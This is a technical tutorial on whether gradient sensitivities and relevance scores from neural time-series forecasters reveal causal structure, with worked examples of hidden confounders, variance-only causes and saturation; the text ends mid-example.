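# Reading causal structure from attribution maps of sequence models: gradient sensitivities, relevance propagation and their failure modes

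## Sequence models, attribution scores and the two graphs

An attribution map of a forecasting network is a table of numbers that measure how strongly each past input affects each prediction. Researchers average such maps over many samples, drop the small entries and draw the rest as arrows between variables. The result looks like a diagram of cause and effect, and people often use it as one, particularly when they can't run an experiment. For example, *Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for large-scale spatiotemporal systems* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws arrows of this kind between 10,512 points on a global grid of sea-level pressure. Whether such arrows mark real causes depends on the scores, the network and what the data leave out.

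### Forecasters and the processes behind the data

The network here is a sequence model: it takes past values of one or more series and returns a prediction of the next ones. It may be a recurrent network, which carries a running summary forward step by step, a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the series, or a transformer, which combines past positions through learned weights called attention. A lag is the number of steps back at which an input lies, and the lag window is the range of past steps that the model receives. For N series and a window of L steps, the prediction for series i is

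x̂ᵢ(t) = fᵢ(x(t−L), …, x(t−1)),

where x(t) stands for all N values at time t. Training usually adjusts f to make the average squared error small. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, f would approach the average next value given everything in the window, which is the best possible predictor by that criterion.

Researchers usually write the data-generating process as one equation per variable. In *CausalCompass* (2026), a study of how causal discovery methods perform when their assumptions fail, each value is a function of its parents and an independent noise term. A parent is a past variable that appears in the target's equation, though some formulations also allow parents at the same time step. The equations imply that if someone intervened to set a parent to a new value, leaving the other parents and the noise unchanged, the target would generally change.

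Drawing an arrow from every parent to its target turns the equations into a graph, which commonly takes one of two forms. The lag-resolved graph has a node for each variable at each time step in the window, so its arrows show delays. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on causal discovery from time series, calls it the window graph. The summary graph omits the delays. It has one node per series and an arrow from j to i whenever any lag of j is a parent of i. It is far smaller, and it can contain loops, since two series can drive each other over time. However, according to the survey *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023), a summary graph does not always correspond to a set of structural equations, so it may not support consistent predictions about interventions.

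Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, is the classical tool for finding such arrows. Series j Granger-causes series i if adding j's past to all the other available past values, including i's own, improves the prediction of i. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, expresses this by comparing the error variance of the best predictor that uses all past values with that of the best predictor that leaves out j's. In a linear model, where x(t) is a weighted sum of past values plus noise, j Granger-causes i exactly when at least one weight from j's past to i is nonzero. Elvira warns that the name can mislead, since the method detects predictive relations among measured signals and not the mechanisms that generate them.

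A nonlinear network has no such list of weights, but the idea carries over. *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* (Tank, Shojaie and colleagues, 2018) defines j as non-causal for i when the function that produces i returns the same value whatever j's past is. For a smooth function, this means that the derivative with respect to j's past is zero everywhere, and a computer can calculate the derivatives of a trained network exactly. The partial derivative of a prediction with respect to one input, ∂x̂ᵢ(t)/∂xⱼ(t−ℓ), is called the sensitivity, or input gradient. The sensitivities form the Jacobian, a table with N rows and N·L columns. The Jacobian of a linear model is the table of weights, but in a nonlinear model its entries vary from one stretch of data to the next, so researchers average their absolute or squared values over many samples.

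An attribution score measures how much one input matters to one prediction. Sensitivities are one kind. Others come from relevance propagation, which divides a prediction among the inputs layer by layer, or from integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The "attribution graphs" that researchers draw for language models, as in *SCAN* (2026), are different because their nodes are internal features of the network, each at a certain layer and word position, rather than measured variables.

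### A chain of three variables

A small example shows why sensitivities are more promising than correlations. Take three series:

X1(t) = 0.9·X1(t−1) + noise

X2(t) = 0.8·X1(t−1) + noise

X3(t) = 0.5·X2(t−1) + noise

The noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The lag-resolved graph has three arrows, each at lag 1: from X1 to itself, from X1 to X2, and from X2 to X3. X1 affects X3 only through X2, two steps later.

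The correlation between X1(t−2) and X3(t) is nevertheless large. X1 has variance 1/(1−0.81) ≈ 5.26, X2 has 0.64·5.26 + 1 ≈ 4.37, and X3 has 0.25·4.37 + 1 ≈ 2.09. Putting the equation for X2 into the one for X3 gives X3(t) = 0.4·X1(t−2) plus noise, so the covariance is 0.4·5.26 ≈ 2.11, and dividing by √(5.26·2.09) gives a correlation of about 0.63. The best predictor of X3(t), meanwhile, is 0.5·X2(t−1) and nothing else. With a window of two steps the comparison looks like this:

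| Input | Correlation with X3(t) | Sensitivity of the best predictor of X3(t) |
|---|---|---|
| X1(t−1) | 0.57 | 0 |
| X1(t−2) | 0.63 | 0 |
| X2(t−1) | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| X2(t−2) | 0.50 | 0 |
| X3(t−1) | 0.36 | 0 |
| X3(t−2) | 0.33 | 0 |

A graph drawn from the correlations could easily give X3 six parents. The oddest entry is X1(t−1), which correlates with X3 at 0.57 even though a change to it could not reach X3 before time t+1. They correlate because X1 changes slowly, so its value one step back resembles its value two steps back. The sensitivities avoid these errors because a partial derivative changes one input while holding the other five fixed. Once X2(t−1) is fixed, X1(t−2) adds no information about X3.

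The zero for X1(t−2) means only that it has no direct influence on X3(t). Raising X1(t−2) by one unit in the real process would still raise X3(t) by 0.4 on average, through X2(t−1), which the derivative holds fixed. Holding X2(t−1) fixed is right for finding parents. Nauta, Bucur and Seifert (2019), in *Causal Discovery with Attention-Based Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that methods that analyse two series at a time often fail to distinguish direct causes from indirect ones, whereas methods that use all the variables can.

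For the chain as a whole, the Jacobian of the best predictor has 18 entries. Only three are nonzero (0.9, 0.8 and 0.5), and they correspond exactly to the arrows in the process. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) proves a version of this correspondence for a wide class of nonlinear processes, under assumptions about noise, timing and hidden variables.

### What the network uses and what the world does

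In the chain, algebra gives the best predictor. In practice, a trained network approximates it, and the scores describe that network. There are therefore two distinct graphs. The process graph contains the direct causes in the process that generated the data. The model graph contains the inputs on which the trained network's predictions depend. Reading causes off an attribution map means inferring the model graph from the scores, then the process graph from the model graph.

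The two graphs can differ even when the forecasts are good. Suppose training on the chain produces the predictor 0.25·X2(t−1) + 0.2·X1(t−2) for X3(t). Its error variance is 1.06, compared with an unavoidable 1.00, so a check of forecasting accuracy would be unlikely to reveal the error. The predictor's sensitivity to X1(t−2) is 0.2, which correctly describes the network, but in the process itself X3(t) does not depend directly on X1(t−2).

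More training would fix that case, but it would not help if X2 were missing from the recordings. The best predictor of X3(t) from the remaining series would then be 0.4·X1(t−2), with error variance 1.25, so even a perfect forecaster would show a clear sensitivity where the full process graph has no arrow. Elvira calls a missing variable like X2 a hidden mediator and distinguishes it from a hidden common cause. When a mediator is hidden, the effect is real and the only mistake is calling it direct. A hidden common cause may produce a predictive link between two quantities that do not influence each other. In Elvira's simplified cardiovascular example, this can happen with heart rate and blood pressure if nobody records breathing, which drives both.

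Processes without noise make trouble of another sort. Butler and colleagues give a pair of series in which X drives Y and Y never affects X:

X(t) = 3.9·X(t−1)·(1 − X(t−1))

Y(t) = 3.7·Y(t−1)·(1 − Y(t−1) − 0.2·X(t−1))

Since the second equation has no noise, one can solve it for X(t−1) and so recover X from two successive values of Y. Butler and colleagues conclude that a Granger analysis would report an arrow from Y to X. A neural forecaster could therefore predict X perfectly with either of two functions, one that uses X's own past and one that uses only Y's, and the squared error does not distinguish them. Here the process graph is fixed, but the model graph depends on which solution training happens to reach.

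Published work does not always distinguish the two graphs. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025) states that a near-zero gradient means the prediction is insensitive to an input, "indicating the absence of a causal relationship". But the gradient measures only the network's sensitivity at the data points where it is computed, which does not establish that the input has no causal effect in the plant. Yan and colleagues more carefully describe their edges as "neural-Granger sensitivities rather than interventional effects", suited to suggesting hypotheses about mechanisms.

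### From coefficients to gradients

The practice grew out of linear Granger tests, and the early neural methods still relied on something like a coefficient. Tank and colleagues trained a separate network for each target series, with a penalty that pushes all of an input series' first-layer weights to exactly zero unless the series improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. An input whose weights are all zero cannot influence the prediction, but an input with nonzero weights may not influence it either, because the weights can cancel one another deeper in the network. Tank and colleagues relied on the penalty to make this unlikely. Nauta and colleagues also used one network per target, but they used its attention scores, one per input series, to identify possible causes, and then tested each candidate by randomly permuting its values.

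The need for separate networks was a real drawback. It arose because a network that forecasts all the series together mixes every input in its first hidden layer and passes the mixture to every output, so no first-layer weight belongs to a particular pair of series. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) accepts this objection and looks for another way to extract the structure from a joint model. Derivatives are one option, since they track an input's influence through all the layers to one chosen output. Suryadi, Ong and Chew (2022), in *Jacobian Granger Causal Neural Networks for Analysis of Stationary and Nonstationary Data*, used the Jacobian to measure a variable's importance and added a procedure for choosing the threshold. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*, then applied the Jacobian to a single network for all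 targets. By 2026 the forecaster was often a transformer. Yan and colleagues took its Jacobian, while Wang and colleagues used relevance propagation, having found that attention weights in deep transformers carry little information about the structure.

### Measuring agreement with a known graph

When the process graph is known, usually because the data are simulated, researchers can count how many arrows a method got right. Precision is the share of reported arrows that are real, recall is the share of real arrows that the method reported, and F1 combines the two:

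F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

If a method reported the three true arrows of the chain plus a false one from X1(t−2) to X3(t), its precision would be 0.75, its recall 1 and its F1 about 0.86. These scores compare the reported arrows with the process graph, so a method can score lower because it describes the network accurately. This would happen with the imperfect forecaster that has the sensitivity of 0.2.

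Computing F1 requires a threshold to turn the scores into a graph. AUROC and AUPRC instead measure how well the scores rank candidate arrows across all thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen real arrow scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and guessing gives roughly the share of candidates that are real.

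The difference between AUROC and AUPRC matters when real arrows are rare, as they are in most large systems. A summary graph over 100 series has 10,000 candidate arrows, counting those from a series to itself. Suppose 100 are real and a method spreads them evenly through the top 1,000 places of its ranking. Its AUROC is about 0.95. But at any threshold within those 1,000 places, about nine in ten reported arrows are false, so the AUPRC is only about 0.1 and F1 is at most roughly 0.18 at any threshold. Zhou and colleagues prefer AUPRC for sparse graphs because a method can get a high AUROC mostly by recognising unrelated pairs.

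## When a perfect forecaster's sensitivities identify the causes

The match between sensitivities and arrows in the three-variable chain is a special case of Wang and colleagues' theorem. The theorem shows what we could learn about causes from an ideal forecaster, which knows the exact probability distribution of the next value given the past. It doesn't cover how close a trained network comes to that ideal.

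### The theorem and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues write each variable as

xᵢ(t) = fᵢ(Pa(i,t), U(t), Nᵢ(t)),

where Pa(i,t) is the set of lagged parents, U(t) stands for processes that nobody observes, and Nᵢ(t) is noise, independent of the past and of U. Let p(xᵢ(t) | past) be the probability density of the target given everything in the lag window. For each series j and lag ℓ, they define

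H = E[(∂ log p(xᵢ(t) | past) / ∂xⱼ(t−ℓ))²],

where E is the average over the data. The theorem is that H is positive if and only if xⱼ(t−ℓ) is a parent of xᵢ(t).

Statisticians call a derivative of a log-density a score, which is unrelated to an attribution score, so H is the score gradient energy, or score energy for short. A sensitivity tracks only the predicted value, while the score energy also picks up changes in the width or shape of the distribution around it. The score energy applies to one lag at a time, with all other inputs held fixed, including other lags of the same series. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) has a matching definition of Granger causality, under which one series may Granger-cause another at lag 1 but not at lag 2.

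The theorem rests on six assumptions:

- Conditional exogeneity: once the parents are known, the unobserved processes are independent of all the other inputs.
- No same-step effects: every cause takes at least one time step to act.
- Lag-window coverage: the window reaches back far enough to include every parent.
- Faithfulness: variables are independent, or conditionally independent, only where the graph implies it.
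- Full support: the inputs have a joint density that fills a rectangle (a box with one dimension per input), so any combination of individually possible values can occur. Strongly correlated series may come close to violating this.
- Smoothness: the conditional density is positive, and its logarithm has derivatives with a finite mean square.

### The proof

Fix one target Y, and let X₁, …, X_d be the inputs, one for each series at each lag. Let S be the set of inputs that are parents of Y.

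The first step of the proof is to show that the distribution of Y given all the inputs depends only on the parents. Y is a function of its parents together with U and the noise. The noise is independent of all the inputs, and by conditional exogeneity the other inputs add no information about U once the parents are known. Averaging over U and the noise therefore gives p(y | x) = p(y | x_S), where x_S is the parents' values. If Xⱼ is not a parent, xⱼ does not appear in this density, so the derivative with respect to xⱼ is zero everywhere and H is zero.

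For the other direction, suppose that H is zero for some input Xⱼ. An average of squares can vanish only if the squares themselves vanish almost everywhere, so log p has zero slope in xⱼ at almost every point. Now compare two input combinations that differ only in xⱼ, with values a and b. The difference between their log-densities is the integral of the slope along the line that joins them:

log p(y | b, rest) − log p(y | a, rest) = ∫ₐᵇ (∂ log p / ∂xⱼ) dxⱼ = 0.

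So Y is independent of Xⱼ given the other inputs. The rectangle matters because the line has to stay inside the region where data occur. If that region had a gap, the slope could be zero on both sides even though the density differed between them.

It remains to show that Xⱼ is not a parent of Y. If it were, the graph would contain an arrow from Xⱼ to Y, which conditioning on other variables cannot block. The graph would then not imply the independence, so by faithfulness the independence could not hold.

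Conditional exogeneity, delayed effects and a long enough window prevent false arrows. Full support and faithfulness ensure that every real arrow is found. So when an assumption fails, it is often possible to tell whether to expect false arrows or missing ones.

### Gaussian noise

The score energy becomes simpler when Y = f(X_S) + ε, where ε is normal noise with mean zero and constant variance σ². In that case

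log p(y | x) = −(y − f(x_S))² / (2σ²) + constant,

and its derivative with respect to xⱼ is

((y − f(x_S)) / σ²) · ∂f/∂xⱼ.

The difference y − f(x_S) is just the noise, which equals σZ for a standard normal Z independent of the inputs. Squaring and averaging gives

H = E[Z²] · E[(∂f/∂xⱼ)²] / σ² = G / σ²,

since E[Z²] = 1. Here G is the gradient energy, the squared sensitivity averaged over the data. The function f is the conditional mean, which is what training on squared error aims at. Under this kind of noise, then, the sensitivities of an ordinary forecaster are enough to find the parents.

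G measures how steeply the mean responds, while H measures how large that response is relative to the noise. In the chain, the arrow from X2 to X3 has a sensitivity of 0.5, so G is 0.25. H is also 0.25 because the noise has variance 1. If the noise in X3 had variance 4, G would stay at 0.25 and H would drop to about 0.06.

The noise need not be normal. If it is additive and has a smooth density q that does not depend on the inputs, the same calculation gives H = G · E[(q′/q)²], where the second factor is a positive constant. *Mask2Cause* (Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani, 2026) proves a related result for such noise: if a series does not affect the conditional mean, it does not affect the conditional distribution at all.

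Wang and colleagues' practical procedure depends on this special case. They train on squared error and use relevance propagation in place of G, so the procedure applies to fewer processes than the theorem.

### The earlier result of White and Lu

In econometrics, White and Lu (2010) had already shown in *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems* that, under a form of conditional exogeneity, Granger causality, which is defined by prediction, holds if and only if a corresponding structural causality holds. In their basic definition of structural causality, a series D directly causes Y if changing D's values while holding everything else fixed, including unobserved variables, would change the output of the function that generates Y.

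However, the equivalence uses a weaker definition of cause, in which White and Lu first average over the unobserved variables. For example, let X lie between 0 and 1, let N be uniform noise between 0 and 1, and let Y(t) be X(t−1) + N(t), minus 1 if the sum exceeds 1. For any fixed value of the noise, changing X changes Y, so X is a parent. But Y is uniform whatever X is, so the score energy is zero and no forecaster could benefit from knowing X. Under the averaged definition, X is not a cause. Wang and colleagues count it as a parent but exclude such processes by assuming faithfulness.

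They describe the gap in the older result as structural effects on sets of probability zero. The one-time pad suggests that the gap is wider, since X affects Y at every value. The newer theorem still adds something useful, because the score energy is a single number that one can compute from a fitted density, whereas White and Lu proposed testing for conditional independence with regressions, some of them containing neural-network terms.

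### From the exact distribution to a trained network

The result is a property of the conditional distribution, and its proof does not mention transformers, so it would hold for any model that fits this distribution well enough. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they replaced the transformer with a small convolutional network, it performed comparably in many settings. The title of their paper, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, suggests a connection more specific to transformers than the theorem establishes.

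The theorem also gives no guarantee for a network trained on a finite amount of data. Part of the difficulty is that good predictions do not ensure good derivatives. Suppose a network learns the following predictor of X3(t) in the chain:

0.5·X2(t−1) + 0.05·sin(20·X1(t−2)).

The second term is a small, rapid wobble that has no counterpart in the process. It raises the error variance from 1.00 to 1.00125, an increase too small for an ordinary accuracy check to detect. But its derivative is cos(20·X1(t−2)), whose average square is about 0.5, so the gradient energy of the false arrow would be twice that of the true one. Trained networks are usually smoother than this, but low forecasting error alone doesn't guarantee smoothness.

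Methods that compare losses instead of derivatives have a similar but more manageable problem. One such method fits one model with a source series and another without it, then measures how much the source reduces the loss. Muhammad and colleagues show that when the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the expected reduction equals the true information from the source, plus the modelling error of the model without the source, minus that of the model with it. If both errors are below ε, this reduction is within ε of the true information. Gradient energy has no comparable bound, as the wobble shows.

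The theorem separates H = 0 from H > 0, but in a trained network almost every estimated energy is slightly positive. Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold below which they treat an energy as zero, and the theorem does not help them choose it.

### Causes that act only on the variance

Squared error has a blind spot that remains even with unlimited data. Let X be white noise, meaning that its values are independent of one another, with a standard normal distribution, and let

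Y(t) = exp(X(t−1)/2) · N(t),

where N is also standard normal and independent of X. X controls the size of Y's fluctuations and has no influence on their average. The conditional mean of Y(t) is zero for every value of X(t−1), so the best predictor by squared error is the constant zero, and all its sensitivities are zero.

The score energy does find the cause. Given X(t−1) = x, Y(t) is normal with mean zero and variance eˣ, so

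log p(y | x) = −x/2 − y²e⁻ˣ/2 + constant.

The derivative with respect to x is (y²e⁻ˣ − 1)/2, which equals (N² − 1)/2 because y²e⁻ˣ = N². The variance of N² is 2, so H = 2/4 = 0.5.

A network could learn this dependence if it predicted a variance as well as a mean and were trained to maximize the Gaussian likelihood. Knowing X would then reduce the average negative log-likelihood by 0.25 per step, while the squared error would be about 1.65 with or without X.

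Econometricians distinguish Granger causality in mean from Granger causality in variance. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) notes that causality in variance can occur without causality in mean in GARCH models, a standard family of models for changing volatility. Muhammad and colleagues give two examples. Fluctuations in one financial asset can help predict another's volatility even when they do not help predict its returns. In zebrafish embryos, changes in a binding protein alter how much retinoic acid levels vary over time without altering their mean.

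To measure how much the training objective matters, Muhammad and colleagues simulated systems with 27 arrows between different series, some acting on the mean and the rest only on the variance. They trained two versions of a transformer, one on squared error and one on Gaussian likelihood. For reference, they calculated the AUROC of a method that ranks every mean arrow correctly and ranks the variance arrows at random.

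| Arrows acting only on variance | Reference | Squared error | Gaussian likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 27 | 0.741 | 0.764 | 0.998 |
| 20 of 27 | 0.630 | 0.633 | 0.997 |
| 27 of 27 | 0.500 | 0.521 | 1.000 |

The squared-error version is close to the reference each time, as expected if it finds the arrows that affect the mean and does no better than chance on the others. The network learns its graph as explicit parameters, so the experiment tests the training objective, not whether sensitivities reveal the graph. The simulated data also match the Gaussian likelihood exactly, which may favor the likelihood version. But that version still led by 0.11 to 0.32 on data that other researchers had simulated with history-dependent noise.

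The likelihood objective performs worse than squared error when data are scarce. On one simulated yeast gene network with 100 genes and very short recordings, it scored 0.605 against 0.637 for squared error, a gap Muhammad and colleagues attribute to unstable variance estimates. They recommend squared error for short recordings and for targets whose variance, calculated over a moving window, looks constant.

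The second recommendation is risky. In the example above, the values of Y are independent draws from a single distribution, so the rolling variance is flat even though X drives the variance at every step. The same is true of the example that Muhammad and colleagues use to illustrate variance-only causes. A better check would be to train a second model to predict the squared forecast errors from past values. In the example above, the expected squared error is exp(X(t−1)), which has nonzero sensitivity to X.

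A Gaussian likelihood improves only when the predicted mean or variance improves, so it would not reveal a cause that changed only the skewness of the target. Wang and colleagues suggest more flexible density models for such cases, including mixture density networks and normalizing flows, but did not use them in their experiments.

### Hidden common causes

Missing variables cause the opposite error. Let U be white noise that nobody records, and suppose that it drives A after one step and B after two:

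A(t) = U(t−1) + noise

B(t) = U(t−2) + noise

U and both noise terms are normal with variance 1. A has no influence on B, but A(t−1) helps predict B(t) because both contain U(t−2). Half of A's variance comes from U, so 0.5·A(t−1) is the best estimate of both U(t−2) and B(t). The forecast's sensitivity to A(t−1) is therefore 0.5, and using A reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.5.

The arrow from A to B looks just like a real causal link. It has a definite delay and runs in only one direction, because B's past contains no information about A's next value. More data would only make the arrow more certain, yet intervening to change A would not affect B. The example violates conditional exogeneity. Because B has no recorded parents, this assumption requires U(t−2) to be independent of A(t−1), but their correlation is 0.71.

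No analysis of A and B alone could correct the mistake, because a different process, in which A does cause B, gives them exactly the same joint distribution. In that process, A is white noise with variance 2, and B(t) = 0.5·A(t−1) plus noise of variance 1.5.

Some hidden common causes are harmless. If U reached A and B after the same delay, the two series would be correlated within each time step, but neither one's past would help predict the other, so the score energy would correctly be zero. Conditional exogeneity allows hidden causes like this, which is why Wang and colleagues describe it as weaker than assuming no hidden common causes.

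The exception is narrow because it requires U to have no memory. Suppose instead that each value of U has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and that the forecaster uses one past step. The best predictor of both A(t) and B(t) is then 0.3·A(t−1) + 0.3·B(t−1). The graph now has four arrows, all false, including one from each series to itself. Hidden drivers such as the weather or the business cycle usually do have memory, so in practice the assumption is often not much weaker than requiring that no common cause is missing. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* calls that stronger requirement "the critical bridge" between Granger causality and structural causality.

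White and Pettenuzzo (2010), in *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, state that in linear systems, a series with no structural effect on another Granger-causes it exactly when conditional exogeneity fails. A clear sensitivity therefore means either a direct cause or a failure of exogeneity. In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, hidden variables accordingly lowered precision but left recall at 1.00.

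White and Lu proposed a test for such failures that checks whether the forecast errors still depend on the suspected cause. If they do not, and the series Granger-causes the target, the structural effect is taken to be real. The test has no power in the example of A and B. The forecast error B(t) − 0.5·A(t−1) is independent of A(t−1), so the test would wrongly identify A as a cause of B.

Recording more variables is a better remedy. White and Pettenuzzo recommend adding proxies, which are measured variables that respond to the hidden driver. Suppose a proxy W equals U(t−2) plus noise of variance 0.1. Including W among the inputs reduces the sensitivity of B(t) to A(t−1) from 0.5 to about 0.08. That sensitivity would reach zero only if W measured U perfectly. The sensitivity of B(t) to W is about 0.83. White and Pettenuzzo warn that coefficients on proxies are useful for prediction but have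 no structural meaning. A sequence model doesn't distinguish proxies from other inputs, so a graph drawn from its sensitivities would include an arrow from W to B that the reader has to know to ignore.

### Same-step effects and slow sampling

A forecaster that sees only the past cannot show an arrow between two variables at the same time step. It may also draw a wrong arrow in its place. Suppose Z affects Y after one step, and Y affects X within the same step:

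Y(t) = 0.5·Z(t−1) + noise

X(t) = 0.8·Y(t) + noise

The best predictor of X(t) from the past is 0.4·Z(t−1). The resulting graph has a false arrow from Z to X and is missing the arrow from Y to X.

Y acts here like a hidden mediator, so the error is milder than one from a hidden common cause. Runge (2020), in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, notes that after conditioning on the whole past, the only indirect links left pass through same-step parents of the target. So if no common causes are missing, the false arrow still marks a real influence, but an indirect one.

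Many same-step effects are short delays that the recording is too coarse to resolve, which Runge describes as a frequent situation in practice. Slow sampling can also rearrange the lagged arrows. If the three-variable chain, in which X1 drives X2 and X2 drives X3, is recorded only at every second step, the value X2(t−1), which directly drives X3(t), falls between two recordings. As in the earlier case where X2 was missing, the best predictor of X3(t) is 0.4·X1(t−2), and its sensitivity to the recorded values of X2 is zero. A false arrow from X1 to X3 therefore replaces the true one from X2 to X3. Searching for same-step links would not recover the true arrow either, because the forecast errors of X2 and X3 are uncorrelated.

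### Exact cancellation and inactive causes

Faithfulness excludes effects that cancel. In the example with Z, Y and X, add a direct effect of Z on X:

X(t) = 0.8·Y(t) − 0.4·Z(t−1) + noise.

Z's direct effect of −0.4 on X(t) now offsets its effect of +0.4 through Y, so the best predictor of X(t) does not depend on Z, although Z is a parent.

Wang and colleagues consider such exact cancellations negligible. In linear Gaussian models, the coefficients that produce them form a set of measure zero, and almost any small change to the coefficients ends the cancellation. That is reasonable for processes that nobody regulates, but engineers build control systems to cancel disturbances. If a heating system responds within one time step and fully offsets a drop in outdoor temperature, indoor temperature will appear independent of the weather. Near-cancellation is also enough to hide an arrow in a finite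 sample.

Cancellation between paths is impossible when every effect takes at least one step and every relevant variable is recorded, because the derivative holds all the intermediate values fixed. A cause can still be missed in two other cases: when noise masks it completely, as in the one-time pad, or, probably more often, when it never acted while the data were being collected. Suppose a relief valve opens when the pressure exceeds 10 bar, and the recorded pressure never rose above 8. Pressure is a parent of the flow through the valve, yet its score energy is zero. A small change in the opening pressure would make no difference, so the argument that any perturbation restores faithfulness does not apply.

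### Repairing the graph with a second algorithm

To handle same-step effects and hidden common causes, Wang and colleagues propose passing the graph to another discovery algorithm. They use PCMCI+ and L-PCMCI, which both delete links by testing for conditional independence. Runge's PCMCI+ handles same-step effects. L-PCMCI, a variant, suits nonlinear data with hidden confounders and can find both lagged and same-step relations, according to the review *Causality for Earth Science* (2024).

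PCMCI+ normally works in three phases. It first tests each lagged candidate while conditioning on the strongest other candidates, and drops those it finds independent of the target. (Runge corrected this phase's stopping rule in October 2026 and reports that the numerical results and the proof of consistency still stand.) Next, it adds every possible same-step link and tests these and the remaining lagged links, conditioning on same-step neighbours and on the lagged candidates of both variables. Finally, it assigns directions. Lagged links must point forward in time, but some same-step links stay undirected because both directions fit the data equally well.

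Wang and colleagues replace the first phase with the transformer's graph. This works well for the original example with Z, Y and X. The transformer supplies the arrows from Z to Y and from Z to X, and the algorithm adds a candidate link between Y and X. Z and X are independent conditional on Y(t), so the algorithm removes the false arrow from Z to X. The remaining link must run from Y to X, because if X drove Y, Z and X would have been independent before conditioning on Y, and they were not.

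For data with hidden variables, Wang and colleagues restricted L-PCMCI's search to the edges that the transformer had found. They report that this was substantially more accurate than the transformer alone and required much less searching than starting from all possible links.

The repair assumes that the transformer's graph already contains every true lagged link, because the algorithm searches only among the supplied links and cannot restore a missing one. It therefore cannot recover a cause that affects only the variance and was missed under squared error, or a true parent that the threshold rule removed, perhaps because false arrows from a hidden common cause had higher scores. One missing link can also lead to further errors. In Runge's demonstration on strongly autocorrelated data, the older PC algorithm dropped a true link at lag 1, so it no longer conditioned on that variable and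 then reported a false link at lag 2.

Both the PC algorithm and PCMCI+ assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes, so PCMCI+ would keep the false arrow from A to B. The choice of independence test matters too. Partial correlation, one of the options Runge lists, would find no relation between X and Y in the variance-only example, so the repair would delete the arrow between them even if a density model had correctly found it.

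L-PCMCI allows for hidden common causes, but it cannot distinguish two processes that produce identical data. Given only recordings of A and B, it can at best leave open whether A causes B. A third series, V, might settle the question if it drives A and has no other connection with B. V's past would then be correlated with B if A caused B, but not if a hidden common cause U were responsible. Without such a series, someone would have to intervene on A to find out.

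## Gradient scores and the problem of saturation

Researchers compute several scores from a network's derivatives, including gradient energy, and these scores can rank two inputs in opposite orders. A common reason is saturation, where a prediction depends strongly on an input overall but barely responds to small changes in it at most data points.

### Computing the scores

Plain sensitivities come from backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the inputs. The computer runs the network on one window and stores the intermediate values. Then it starts from one prediction and multiplies together the derivatives of the individual operations. In a recurrent network with state s, the sensitivity to an input ℓ steps back is

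∂x̂ᵢ(t)/∂xⱼ(t−ℓ) = ∂x̂ᵢ(t)/∂s(t−1) · ∂s(t−1)/∂s(t−2) · … · ∂s(t−ℓ)/∂xⱼ(t−ℓ).

If any factor in a chain-rule product is close to zero, the product is small. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one prediction with respect to every series at every lag, so the full Jacobian for a window of N series takes N backward passes. A network that predicts a variance as well as a mean for each series needs twice as many.

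Finite differences avoid derivatives altogether. One raises a single input by a step h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two predictions:

[f(x with xⱼ + h) − f(x with xⱼ − h)] / 2h.

This takes two forward passes per input. With 100 series and 20 lags, a window needs 4,000 forward passes, while the exact Jacobian needs 100 backward passes. Huang, Yao and Divakaran (2025) use this method on a transformer in *Transforming Causality*. They rescale each series so that the distance between its 5th and 95th percentiles is 1, set h to 0.05, and average the differences over all training samples.

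Gradient times input is the product xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ. It estimates how much of the prediction would disappear if xⱼ were zero, assuming f changes linearly as xⱼ goes to zero. It takes almost no computation beyond the gradient, and the relevance scores of Wang and colleagues have this form, with some of the derivatives modified. Multiplying by xⱼ makes the score depend on where the scale puts zero. A temperature of 20 °C is about 293 K, so switching to kelvins would leave the sensitivity unchanged but multiply the score by nearly 15. Wang and colleagues avoid this dependence on units by standardizing every series, which puts zero at the mean.

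Integrated gradients compare the actual input x with a reference input x′, called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input j as

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to x, and the integral averages the gradient along the way. By the chain rule, the scores sum to the integral of the rate at which f changes along the line, which equals f(x) − f(x′). The scores therefore account for the whole difference between the two predictions, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, each of which needs its own backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact value.

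*SmoothGrad* (2017), which comes from image recognition, averages the gradients of many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. According to the review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the noise usually has a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the input's range. Using fifty noisy copies takes fifty times as much computation as a plain gradient.

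In an ideal setting, the choice among most of these scores would not affect the graph. If f is smooth and the data fill a box that contains the baseline, an input's mean absolute gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradient are either all zero or all nonzero. (If the integral vanishes for every endpoint along a line from the baseline, the gradient must be zero along that line.) With a trained network, however, the arrows depend on which scores pass a threshold, and the sizes of the scores can differ greatly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

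### Flat regions

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

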